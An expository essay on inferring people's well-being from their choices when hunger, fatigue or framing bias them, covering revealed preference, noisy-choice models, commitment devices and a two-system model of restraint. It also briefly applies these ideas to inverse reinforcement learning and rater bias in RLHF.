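# Inferring what is good for people from biased choices: revealed preference, deliberative utility and the alternatives

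## The observer's problem: from choices to well-being

Economists, psychologists and designers of machine-learning systems often judge what is good for people by looking at what people choose. This works well when a person knows her options and acts on settled aims, but less well when hunger, fatigue or the wording of a form also affects her choice, because the observer then sees only the combined effect of these influences and what she values. Welfare economists, who study whether people are better off under one arrangement than another, have worked on this problem for decades. Machine-learning researchers took it up in the late 1990s, when they began to work on programs that estimate an agent's goals from its behaviour.

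Suppose Ruth decides at breakfast to have a salad for lunch. After a bad morning, she reaches the canteen tired and takes the chocolate cake instead. By three o'clock she regrets it. A record of what she ate is consistent with at least three conclusions about what was good for her. An observer could conclude that the cake was better, because she took it when both dishes were in front of her, whereas planning to have the salad didn't require her to give anything up. He could also favour the salad, because she planned it while rested and still endorsed the plan afterwards. Or the cake may have been the right lunch for a bad day, and her regret the mistake.

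### From menus to a ranking

A *menu* is the set of options open to a person at one moment. A *choice function* c assigns to each menu A the set c(A) of options the person might take from it. It covers menus she never faces as well as those she does, so an observer nearly always knows only part of it. A *preference ordering* is a ranking of the options that is complete (of any two, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if salad is at least as good as soup, and soup as cake, then salad is at least as good as cake). A *utility function* u assigns a number to each option so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 describe the same ranking of three dishes.

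Not every choice function comes from a ranking. The test is the *Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, which *Theory of Choice*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, states as follows. If menus A and B both contain x and y, and x is in c(A) and y is in c(B), then x is also in c(B). For someone who always chooses a single dish, this means that if she takes salad when cake is on offer, she never takes cake when salad is on offer. The axiom rests on the assumptions that the person chooses by comparing options two at a time and that the comparison between two dishes does not depend on what else is on the menu.

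Suppose the canteen serves salad, soup and cake, and compare two possible records of Ruth's choices.

| Menu | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| salad, soup | salad | salad |
| soup, cake | soup | soup |
| salad, cake | salad | cake |
| salad, soup, cake | salad | salad |

Record 1 satisfies the axiom. From the choices between pairs, the observer infers that salad ranks above soup, soup above cake, and salad above cake. He can then build a utility function by counting how many dishes each dish is at least as good as, including itself. This gives salad 3, soup 2 and cake 1. The choice from the full menu agrees with these numbers.

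Record 2 fails because its pairs form a cycle, so any choice from the full menu would contradict one of them. Choosing salad would contradict the third row, where she chose cake over salad. Choosing soup would contradict the first row, and choosing cake would contradict the second. This is why pairs alone are not enough. According to Kenneth Arrow's 1959 theorem, as presented in lecture notes from MIT, if the observer sees the choice from every menu of two or three options, the axiom holds exactly when the ranking inferred from the choices is complete and transitive. For a finite set of options, then, the axiom holds exactly when someone chooses *as if* she always took the highest-ranked option available.

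Ruth's actual behaviour poses a different problem. Faced with the same two dishes, she picks salad at breakfast and cake at noon. Her regret makes it hard to believe that she is indifferent between them, but an observer could still reach that conclusion by writing c({salad, cake}) = {salad, cake}, because a choice function may select more than one option.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives a numerical example with the same structure. An investment lowers a person's utility by 4 units when she makes it and raises it by 6 units one period later. She gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything after it. In advance, both amounts are in the future, so the investment is worth −½(4) + ½(6) = +1. When it is time to invest, the loss is immediate and the investment is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1. She therefore always plans to invest and then does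 not. For Ruth, the investment is going without cake. An observer would infer opposite rankings from her advance orders alone and from her purchases alone, and each set of choices can satisfy the axiom on its own.

### Two inferences

Inferring what is good for Ruth from her lunch choices takes two steps. The first is to infer a ranking from her choices, and the second is to treat what ranks higher as better for her. *Revealed preference*, as a way of judging welfare, combines both steps. Beshears and colleagues separate them by distinguishing revealed preferences, the tastes that rationalise what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests.

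People's choices don't reveal a single ranking of their options when *choice conditions*, features of a decision such as its default or the chooser's hunger, change the choice without changing the options. Laibson (2010), in lecture slides, gives figures for a typical American firm with a 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. After a year on the job, about 40% of employees take part if they have to sign up on their own initiative, 50% if they can sign up by ticking a box, 70% if the firm asks everyone to make an active choice, and 90% if the firm enrols everyone who does not opt out. Some of these workers would save under one arrangement but not under another, so we can't infer from their choices whether they rank saving above not saving until someone decides which arrangement counts.

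Even consistent choices can be a poor guide to well-being. Someone who always puts her retirement savings into her own employer's shares is choosing consistently. Yet Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers on average rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, and a preference based on confusion about risk is poor evidence of what is good for the person. Consistency also does not show that a person has an objective. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) cites a result by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti that a person who chooses by running down a checklist satisfies the Weak Axiom. If Ruth chooses a meal by ruling out dishes with meat, then cold dishes, then dishes over five euros, an observer can assign her a utility function even though she is not maximising anything.

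Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even a fully rational person's choices may not reveal what is good for her, because her well-being may depend on the menu as well as on the option she takes from it. Suppose she is best off eating an apple when there is nothing else, less well off eating candy when both are available, and worst off eating the apple with the candy in view. She takes the candy whenever she can, but she would be better off if nobody offered it. Her choices don't reveal this, because each one compares only options within a single menu.

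Asking her to choose between the menus may not help the observer. She might pick the larger menu every time because refusing it would mean admitting that she cannot resist the candy, and still be happier if someone else took it away. The example is contrived, but in general, linking choice to welfare requires some assumption that choices cannot test. The usual assumption is that only the outcome matters and that people pursue their own good. Kőszegi and Rabin regard inference from choice, with sensible assumptions of this kind, as the best scientific approach to well-being so far, but they object to leaving the assumptions unstated. Laibson describes equating what people choose with what they should choose as a philosophical position that some economists defend and others reject.

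How hard it is to infer well-being from choices depends on what well-being is. On one view, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, perhaps after correcting for ignorance and confusion. On another, it goes well to the extent that her experiences feel good to her as she has them. On a third, certain things such as health, knowledge and friendship are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Ruth's cake could be good for her on the second view and bad for her on the third. On the first, the answer depends on whether her preference at breakfast or her preference at noon is the one that matters.

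### Noise and bias

So far Ruth has chosen by a fixed rule. Real people also make mistakes, such as misreading the board or picking up the wrong bowl. These are *random errors*, which favour no option in particular. A *bias* moves choices away from what the person would be better off choosing, and does so in the same direction each time the conditions that cause it recur.

The standard model of random error makes choice a matter of probability. On a given menu, the probability that the person takes option x is proportional to exp(u(x)/noise):

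P(x) = exp(u(x)/noise) / Σ exp(u(y)/noise),

where the sum runs over every option y on the menu. With noise close to zero she almost always takes the best option, and with very large noise she picks nearly at random. The rule goes by the names *Boltzmann* and *softmax*, and many authors write it with a "rationality parameter" that is one divided by the noise. The same probabilities result if each option's value gets its own random error, drawn from a skewed bell curve known as the Gumbel distribution, and the person takes the option with the highest total. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes this construction.

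Say that salad is in fact better for Ruth than cake by one unit, and that the noise is also one. She then takes salad with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. If the gap were a tenth of a unit she would take it only 52% of the time. Mistakes are more common when two options are close in value, a property that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) singles out as the important thing the rule gets right about people. It also gives the observer something that a bare ranking does not. Because the frequency of slips depends on the size of the gap, he can work back from one to the other:

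ln(P(salad)/P(cake)) = (u(salad) − u(cake))/noise.

He learns the gap only in units of noise. A gap of ten with noise of ten would produce the same lunches.

Averaging over more choices reduces this kind of error. The observed share of salads will typically miss 73% by about 14 percentage points after ten lunches and by about 1.4 after a thousand. With more lunches, the logarithm of the odds approaches the correct value of 1.

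Now suppose Ruth is tired every day, and tiredness adds a push of two units toward the cake without making the cake any better for her. She chooses as though cake were ahead by one unit, and takes salad 27% of the time. After a thousand lunches, the observer has a precise estimate that cake is better by one unit. The estimate has the wrong sign, and ten thousand lunches would only make him more confident in it. It converges to the difference in value plus the difference in push, and more data of the same kind can't separate the two. If she is tired on half the days and the observer pools them all, she takes salad 50% of the time, and he wrongly concludes that she is indifferent, though she isn't on any of those days.

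Psychologists and economists often trace such a push to an *affective system*, the emotions and drives that pull a person towards an option now. They contrast it with a *deliberative system*, which weighs options by broad goals and later consequences. Formal models add a rule for how the two systems produce a single choice.

Pooling the choices of many people works much like pooling many lunches. Beshears and colleagues note that when people's errors average out near zero, a crowd's behaviour is informative about the central tendency of its members' interests, but not about how much those interests differ. When the errors do not average out, the crowd's behaviour is misleading, and they think employees' holdings of their own firm's stock are probably an example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about the paid raters whose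 judgements developers use to train language models. If raters' moods and stress levels vary independently around a stable judgement, they add noise that averages out as the dataset grows. If one state is persistently more common and shifts judgements in one direction, its effect remains after averaging, even when raters work independently. The statistical argument is sound, but the paper offers the shift in raters' states as a hypothesis to test and does not show that it occurs.

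### The same problem for a machine

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a *reward function*, a numerical score for outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) traces the idea to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, and describes its aim as avoiding designing a reward by hand. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the first algorithms looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones used the exponential rule for noisy choice.

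Inferring a reward function from behaviour is like inferring a ranking from choices, and it needs an assumption about the *planner*, the rule, rational or biased, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Suppose a program starts with equal probabilities for two hypotheses about Ruth, that salad is worth one unit more to her than cake and that cake is worth one unit more than salad. Its data are ten lunches, at which she chose cake seven times and salad three times. If the planner is the noisy-choice rule with noise of one, these choices favour the cake hypothesis by a factor of exp(4), about 55, and the program assigns a 98% probability to her valuing cake more. Now suppose that the planner instead adds two units to the pull of cake when Ruth is tired, and that the data record her as tired on all ten days. Under the cake hypothesis she should then have chosen cake about 95% of the time,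 so three salads would be unlikely. With this planner, the program assigns a 97% probability to her valuing salad more.

Most systems make the first of these assumptions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold the rationality parameter fixed in models trained on human ratings, which amounts to treating every departure from the reward as uniform noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe what can go wrong in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model might predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

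The question of well-being arises when someone uses the estimate, for instance in a program that orders Ruth's lunch for her. Even with a correct planner, the estimate gives only the score that she pursues. Whoever builds the program has to decide whether a higher score is good for her, and observing more of her lunch choices cannot settle that, for the reason Kőszegi and Rabin give.

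## When choice is taken as proof of preference

An observer who judges well-being by revealed preference concludes that the cake was better for Ruth because she took it. It is easy to show that this inference doesn't hold for every choice. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers the water in the sense that she was most disposed to choose it after taking her promise into account, but the wine is what attracts her, which is another sense of preference. Her choice shows only her disposition, and Fanciullo argues that her welfare depends on the attraction. Despite such exceptions, the assumption that people choose what is better for them could still be the best one available, and the case for it is stronger than this example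 suggests.

### The case for trusting the chooser

Ruth knows things about her lunch that nobody watching her could easily find out. She knows that the salad upset her stomach last week, that she had a bad morning, and that she is going for a run at five. Someone who overrules her with a nutrition table has less information than she does. She also has to live with the result, so she has a reason to choose well.

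Observers also make mistakes and have their own interests. In *The Economist as Therapist*, Loewenstein and Haisley report the economist Edward Glaeser's argument that the officials who design policies to correct people's choices are no more rational than the people they correct, and care more about their own welfare than about anyone else's. Loewenstein and Haisley grant that he has a point, but reply that a detached person does better in some predictable situations, such as when the chooser faces a temptation that the official doesn't, or when a medical decision takes more working out than most patients can manage. This is a better reply to the charge of incompetence than to the charge of self-interest, because a canteen manager who isn't tempted by the cake may still earn more by selling it.

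Choices are also easy to observe. An economist with purchase records can compare the situations of millions of people without asking how any of them feel or deciding what a good life contains. Fanciullo suspects that this is the only real motive for the view. It is a serious practical advantage, but it doesn't show that choices measure well-being.

Glaeser's argument is about who should have the power to steer choices, so someone could accept it and still think that Ruth chose badly. Someone could also think so while accepting an argument that Loewenstein and Haisley attribute to Robert Sugden and to Jonathan Klick and Gregory Mitchell, that people should be free to make mistakes and learn from them, since it presupposes that people make mistakes. Loewenstein and Haisley answer that learning requires another try, which a worker who discovers just before retirement that her savings are too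 small does not get. Ruth's knowledge of her own circumstances, by contrast, does make her choice better evidence of what is good for her. It supports a presumption in favour of her choice, which an observer could set aside given a specific reason to think that something other than her knowledge and aims produced the choice.

### Welfare defined as choice

The economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer take a stricter position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011). They criticize neuroeconomics, which brings psychology and brain measurements into economics. Some of its supporters want welfare analysis to use "true utility", meaning what makes people happy, instead of "choice utility", meaning what governs their choices. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that economists already use the word "welfare" to refer to choice. When economists say a person's welfare is higher under one arrangement,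 they mean that she would choose it. Gul and Pesendorfer consider whether it would make her happier a separate question that falls outside economics. According to Loewenstein and Haisley, Gul and Pesendorfer distinguish the economist's role as a social scientist from the role of adviser or advocate, and call an economist who takes on the second role an "economist/therapist".

On this usage, saying the cake was better for Ruth's welfare means only that she would choose it, so her regret is no evidence against the cake. Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, objects that this part of the argument is a definition of economics, and that a definition can't be debated but provides no evidence either. I think the larger problem arises when somebody wants advice.

 

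Kőszegi and Rabin point out that economists teach millions of students when interfering with free exchange makes people worse off, and that this lesson depends on the assumption that people tend to choose what maximises their own well-being. If "worse off" means only "without something they would have chosen", the lesson is still true, but a government that cares about how people's lives go has no reason to act on it. An economist who defines welfare as what people choose, and also presents it as worth promoting, needs evidence that choices track well-being.

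In a note on Gul and Pesendorfer's essay, Schipper argues that standard economics doesn't meet its own requirement, because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

Loewenstein and Haisley's main reply is that a measure which assumes people make no mistakes can't detect the mistakes that some policies are meant to correct. In Laibson's figures, automatic enrolment raises participation in the retirement plan from about 40% to about 90%. If the workforce is the same in both cases, at least half the workers are out of the plan without automatic enrolment and in it with automatic enrolment. Revealed preference implies that each of these workers is best off out of the plan in the first case and best off in it in the second, so it can't show which arrangement serves them better.

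An economist who accepts the same premise must also interpret behaviour that looks plainly harmful as good for the person. Loewenstein and Haisley cite a finding that nearly half of heart-attack patients prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs stop taking them within a year. Some of these patients presumably have good reasons, such as side effects or cost, so the figure doesn't show how many are making a mistake. But an economist who assumes that people don't make mistakes has concluded that none of them are before examining the evidence.

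### Conditions that should not matter

Retirement plans provide some of the best evidence that the way a choice is set up changes what people choose. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before and after a company introduced automatic enrolment. Participation was significantly higher among those hired afterwards. On its own, this could reflect the effort of signing up, which a busy worker might reasonably put off. Effort is a weaker explanation for why a substantial fraction of participants under automatic enrolment kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination few of the employees hired earlier had picked. If it had suited so many workers, more of the earlier ones should have chosen it.

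Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees' taking the default as investment advice. Workers who never get round to changing the fund have not ranked the funds at all, while those who think the firm recommends the default are acting on what they take to be information. If they are wrong, they are wrong about what the firm meant. Enrolment records alone don't show which workers chose badly.

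Even a name can change what people buy. Camerer describes research finding that people ate less beef when the media began to write about "mad cow disease" instead of using its scientific name, bovine spongiform encephalopathy. He doubts that people learned anything from the new name, and thinks it more likely that it caught their attention and stirred their emotions.

Hunger is a more difficult case because it affects how much people enjoy food as well as what they choose. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen separated the two effects. They asked people to choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks a week before delivery, and offered the choice again when the snacks arrived. Some people made the advance choice when hungry and others just after eating, and the snacks were due either at a time of day when people are usually hungry or soon after lunch.

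Like Ruth, people picked unhealthy snacks more often on the spot than they had a week ahead. But when choosing in advance, people who were hungry also asked for more unhealthy snacks than people who had just eaten, even for delivery at the same time of day. Being hungry when ordering has almost no bearing on how good a chocolate bar will be a week later.

Kőszegi and Rabin cite a similar experiment with higher stakes, by Louis Giordano and colleagues (2002). Long-term heroin addicts put a money value on a dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, which they would receive at a set time and in a set state of deprivation. Addicts who had recently had a dose paid significantly less than those who were going without. Both groups were buying the same thing for the same future situation, so at least one group was misjudging it. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate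 cravings they aren't feeling at the time. The comparison alone would also fit the opposite explanation, that the deprived addicts overestimated their future cravings. Either way, the price an addict pays is an unreliable guide to what the dose will be worth to him.

### Paying for fewer options

A *commitment device* is an arrangement a person makes now to remove an option later or make it more expensive. Ruth might pay for her salad at breakfast and tell the canteen not to let her change the order. If she expected to want the salad at noon anyway, this would be pointless, and she couldn't switch if the kitchen ran out of good lettuce. If she pays extra for the arrangement, the natural explanation is that she expects to choose the cake and doesn't want herself to. Her payment is stronger evidence than her plan alone, because the plan cost her nothing.

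In the investment example from Beshears and colleagues, a person values an investment at +1 in advance but knows that she won't go through with it. She would therefore pay up to 1 unit for a contract that commits her to investing. When the time comes, she values the investment at −1 and would pay up to 1 unit to get out of the contract. Her willingness to pay in advance reveals that she disagrees with her own later choice, and by how much. It doesn't reveal which judgement is right, because she would later pay just as much to reverse the decision. An observer who sides with the earlier judgement needs a separate argument for it.

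A person may want to commit in advance without disagreeing with the choice she would otherwise make later. An example with an apple and candy comes from Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation. Suppose the apple is worth 10 to her when it is the only option, the candy is worth 7 when both are available, and the apple is worth 5 if she has to resist the candy. She would pay up to 3 to have the candy removed. If it stays, she is right to take it, since 7 is more than 5. The temptation makes her worse off, but she makes no mistake at either stage. An observer who sees her pay for a smaller menu can't tell from this alone whether she expects to choose badly or expects to find the choice unpleasant.

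A lack of demand for commitment devices doesn't show that people endorse their later choices. Kőszegi and Rabin note that someone may turn down a commitment device because she wrongly predicts that she won't give in, and that in simple settings she looks the same as a fully rational person who dislikes binding herself. Smoking is a more familiar case of people choosing what they may not endorse. Loewenstein and Haisley observe that few smokers have illusions about the health risks, that many don't believe the benefits of smoking exceed the costs, and that they often spend a lot of time and money trying to quit.

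### Redescribing the options

A defender of revealed preference can remove the inconsistency by describing the options more finely. On this account, Ruth chose salad-when-rested over cake-when-rested, and later cake-when-tired over salad-when-tired. The Weak Axiom rules out conflicting choices only between options that appear on both menus, and the two menus now have none in common, so no choice she makes from them can violate it.

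Camerer regards this flexibility as Gul and Pesendorfer's more interesting argument, and he agrees that the language of preferences can cover a great deal. For example, he cites a study in which restaurant customers who drank alcohol tipped about two percentage points more. An economist can call alcohol and tipping complements, meaning goods that people value more together. But Camerer objects that such translations become clumsy, and that past a certain point it is easier to borrow the psychologists' concepts.

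Sometimes the finer description is correct because the condition changes what the person gets. Cake tastes better to a hungry person, and an umbrella is worth more in the rain. But in the snack experiment, the condition that changed was hunger at the time of ordering. To defend consistency there, the defender has to say that crisps for next Tuesday ordered while hungry are a different good from those ordered after lunch, even though they will taste the same. Likewise, a retirement fund earns the same return whether the worker ticked a box to get it or did nothing.

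If any condition can define a new good, whatever a person chooses is by definition the best option on the menu. Suppose Ruth misreads the board and orders soup she dislikes. Someone who takes choice as proof of preference can say that she prefers soup-when-misreading-the-board. Nothing she could do in the canteen would then count as a mistake. An observer also can no longer learn about one situation from another, since her choices when rested are not evidence of what she values when tired. Her choices are consistent, but they don't help him decide when the canteen should take orders. Bernheim and Rangel avoid attributing an underlying objective to the chooser and define welfare directly in terms of choice.

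A redescription can be more informative when evidence other than choice constrains it. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who always shares with others if she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier if nobody asked her. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) address cases like this by redefining what a person consumes as the resulting sensations, including guilt, pride and anxiety about the act of choosing. They then combine choices with people's reports of their own well-being, which could have contradicted the redescription. Applying this approach to classic experiments on sharing, they find that standard revealed-preference methods mismeasure welfare, even when these include choices between menus, and that reported happiness and satisfaction are not enough on their own.

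### Finding mistakes in choices

Kőszegi and Rabin propose that choices can reveal a person's mistakes as well as her preferences if the observer adds an assumption about her aims. The observer starts with a setting where her wants are obvious, so that her choices there reveal what she believes. If those beliefs are systematically wrong, he uses them to interpret her choices in settings where her wants are less obvious.

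Their illustration uses bets on a fair coin. The added assumption is that she wants more money and doesn't care for its own sake which side the coin lands on. The observer sees these choices:

| Flips she has just seen | Bet she takes | Bet she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
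| none | $90 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails |
| none | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |

After a fair coin lands heads three times, she turns down a bet with an even chance of $120 or $90 and takes one with an even chance of $120 or $85. Anyone who wants more money should prefer the first bet, whatever her attitude to risk. When she has seen no flips, she chooses the better bet whether it pays more on heads or on tails, so she has no general preference for tails. The pattern fits the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

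The observer now offers her bets that pay in fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. After three tails, she again takes the four-fruit bet that pays oranges on the side she thinks is due. When she has seen no flips, she prefers the five-fruit bets. An observer who knows about the fallacy can infer that she likes oranges more than apples and is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of getting oranges. An observer who assumed that she understood coins would struggle to explain why she sometimes chooses less fruit. Suppose she puts the chance of tails at 70% after three heads and values each additional piece of the same fruit equally. Her choice then implies that an orange is worth more than about 1.8 apples to her. Her bets are a poor way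 to satisfy this preference, and the observer could find it only by recognising her mistake.

He can also say what would make her better off. Suppose she can be offered either the first row's two bets on coin A, which has just come up heads three times, or two slightly worse bets on a new coin B. One of the coin B bets pays $120 on heads and $89 on tails, and the other pays $84 on heads and $120 on tails. She picks the bad bet on coin A, worth $102.50 on average, but the good one on coin B, worth $104.50. She is therefore better off with coin B, although each of its bets pays a little less than its counterpart on coin A. If she could choose between the coins, she might well choose A, because it offers more money and she thinks she can predict it.

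She might also enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails. This explanation would match the conclusion about her welfare only if betting were also better for her when she hasn't seen any flips. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that no behaviour could rule this out. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it applies to bets she hasn't made yet, while the odd tastes have to be tailored to her choices afterwards. But they think economists are often right to find a sensible motive where others see an error.

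*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's aims from her errors, so some added assumption is unavoidable. In the coin example the assumption is hard to dispute, and her beliefs about the coin can be factually wrong. Kőszegi and Rabin themselves say that the method is least controversial for errors about objective facts. Treating every departure from consistent choice as a mistake and reconstructing the "true" preferences behind it is more contentious. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this practice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

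The method applies partly to Ruth's lunches. Suppose an observer pays her for accurate forecasts of her own lunches, and she predicts four cakes next month and then eats fifteen. If she wants the money and had no reason to misstate her forecast, he has good evidence that she underestimates how much cake will tempt her on a bad day. Although she was wrong about what she would do, he can't tell from her forecasts whether she was also wrong to eat the cake.

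## How two systems produce one choice

Ruth plans at breakfast to have salad for lunch but takes cake at noon. To learn from both facts, an observer needs an account of how her plan and her craving combine into one choice. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2004), in *Animal Spirits*, model behaviour as the result of interaction between the deliberative and affective systems. They focus on the factors that shift influence from one system to the other, because those factors yield predictions that experiments can test.

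### The cost of restraint

Let U(x) be the deliberative utility of option x, which is the value Ruth's deliberative system gives it. Let M(x) be the strength of her affective system's push towards x. Suppose the canteen has salad (U = 10, M = 0), a sandwich (U = 8, M = 4) and cake (U = 3, M = 10). The salad best serves her goals, she craves the cake most, and the sandwich comes second on both counts.

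Taking the cake requires no restraint, because nothing else on the menu tempts her more. To take another dish she has to hold back, and the amount of holding back is the gap between the strongest push on the menu and the push towards the dish she takes. If a is the most tempting option on the menu, the gap is M(a) − M(x), which is 10 for the salad, 6 for the sandwich and 0 for the cake. Each unit of the gap costs her h, the *cost of restraint*, which the model takes to rise with fatigue or stress. Subtracting the total cost from deliberative utility gives the *objective function*, the quantity that the whole person maximises:

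V(x) = U(x) − h[M(a) − M(x)].

The formula is an illustrative model of the two-system idea. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) derives a formula of the same form from assumptions about choice, but with a single function in place of h times M.

| Dish | U | M | V at h = 0.2 | V at h = 0.8 | V at h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salad | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −5 |
| sandwich | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 3.2 | −1 |
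| cake | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ruth takes the salad when h is 0.2, the sandwich when it is 0.8 and the cake when it is 1.5. Her goals and cravings are the same in all three cases, and only the difficulty of resisting has changed.

Multiplying out the bracket gives a simpler rule for predicting her choice:

V(x) = U(x) + hM(x) − hM(a).

The last term is the same for every dish on a given menu, so it cannot affect her choice. She therefore chooses the dish with the highest U + hM. The salad scores 10, the sandwich 8 + 4h and the cake 3 + 10h, so she takes the salad when h is below 0.5, the sandwich when h is between 0.5 and about 0.83, and the cake when h is higher than that. Only the product of h and M matters, so doubling every M and halving h would leave every value of V unchanged.

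If the sandwich sells out on a day when h is 0.8, Ruth takes the cake rather than the salad, because the cake scores 11 and the salad 10. The deliberative utility of her lunch falls from 8 to 3. An observer who saw only this lunch might think she was too tired to restrain herself at all, but she would have shown some restraint if the sandwich had been available.

As long as h stays fixed, each dish has a fixed score, so Ruth's choices satisfy the Weak Axiom. At h = 0.8 they consistently reveal the ranking sandwich, cake, salad, although her deliberative system ranks salad first. An observer finds inconsistency only when comparing days on which h differs.

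The term hM(a) does not affect her choice, but it does affect V. Suppose the canteen stops selling cake and h is still 0.8. Ruth still takes the sandwich, but it is now the most tempting dish on the menu and choosing it requires no restraint, so V rises from 3.2 to 8. She is better off by 4.8 if V measures her well-being, but no better off if U does, because she eats the same sandwich.

The model can also explain why Ruth plans to have salad, if the affective system responds mainly to what is immediately available. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, assume that a person's impulsive side is indifferent between options that arrive later. At breakfast every dish would then have the same M, so restraint would take no effort and Ruth would order by U alone. The snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen suggests that this assumption is too strong, since hungry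 people asked for more unhealthy snacks even for delivery a week later. If Ruth is hungry when she orders at breakfast, her order may already reflect some of the craving the observer hoped to exclude.

### What pushes, and what restraint costs

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) calls hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods, pain and drug craving visceral factors. They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and they make particular things more desirable. A hungry person becomes short-sighted about food, but Loewenstein expects her to choose between money now and money later as a well-fed person would, if she can't spend the money on food. This is a reason to attach M to each option instead of giving Ruth a general level of impatience. Someone who inferred from her choice of cake that she discounts the future would probably also expect her to save too little for retirement, and the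 choice is poor evidence of that.

A strong impulse can also make people act against their correct beliefs. Loewenstein's example is people with phobias, who typically know that the thing they fear is harmless but still can't act on that knowledge. The gambler in Kőszegi and Rabin's example has a false belief about coins, and correcting it would improve her bets, but telling Ruth how much sugar is in the cake might not change what she eats for lunch.

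Loewenstein also describes how the effect changes with intensity. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly leaves work early. At moderate intensity people struggle with themselves, for example by putting the alarm clock on the other side of the room. At the extreme they hardly decide anything, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. The formula suits the mild and moderate cases. It fits the driver poorly because it implies that he chose to sleep when resisting became too hard, although he made no such choice.

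Restraint could involve effort, discomfort and the loss of a pleasure within reach. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2006) argue in *We Can Do This the Easy Way or the Hard Way* that emotions also play a part in self-control. People learn to feel guilt and fear when they give in to temptation, and because these feelings are immediate, they make up for the tendency to neglect later harm. But a dieter who eats the cake anyway suffers both the harm to her health and the guilt.

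The formula leaves this out, because it lowers V when Ruth resists temptation but not when she gives in. Suppose eating the cake also brings 2 units of guilt. When h is 0.9, V without guilt is 1 for the salad, 2.6 for the sandwich and 3 for the cake. The prospect of guilt lowers V for the cake to 1, so she takes the sandwich and never feels guilty. When h is 1.5, guilt again lowers V for the cake from 3 to 1, but V for the sandwich is −1, so she eats the cake and feels guilty. Guilt helps her in the first case, but in the second it only makes her worse off. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue suspect that people apply guilt too widely, including to meals they have every reason to eat.

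### Cake, fruit salad and seven digits

With only two options, cake and fruit salad, the model predicts that a person takes the cake when

h[M(cake) − M(fruit)] > U(fruit) − U(cake).

Because h multiplies the difference in push, a higher h should affect the choice a lot when the cake is much more tempting than the fruit and hardly at all when the two are equally tempting. Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, ran an experiment that varied both h and the difference in push. They were testing a psychological theory that emotional reactions arise automatically while thoughts about consequences need mental capacity, but their design fits the formula well.

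They told 165 students that the study was about memory. Each student memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number and walked alone to another room to recall it. On the way, the student passed a cart with two snacks, chocolate cake and fruit salad, and took a ticket for one of them. Some students saw the real snacks and others saw photographs. The percentages who chose cake were as follows.

| Display | Two digits to remember | Seven digits to remember |
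|---|---|---|
| real snacks | 41% | 63% |
| photographs | 45% | 42% |

Students chose cake more often after memorising the longer number, but only when the cake itself was on the cart. They also rated the strength of their urge to take each snack on a scale from 1 to 7. With real snacks, the urge for cake was about one point stronger than the urge for fruit, whichever number they had memorised. With photographs, the difference was about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. In terms of the formula, the memory task appears to have raised h without changing M, while the photographs appear to have reduced the gap in M.

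This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each group had about 41 students, so the rise from 41% to 63% is a difference of about nine people. The test of whether the memory task had a larger effect with real snacks gave a borderline p-value of 0.05. Students gave their ratings after choosing, so they may have adjusted their reports of an urge to match their choice.

Even taken at face value, the result would not justify dismissing students' choices of cake under the heavier load as effects of the memory task. About 41% of students took the cake when they had only two digits to remember. If the groups were otherwise alike, roughly two-thirds of those who took it with seven digits in mind would also have taken it with only two.

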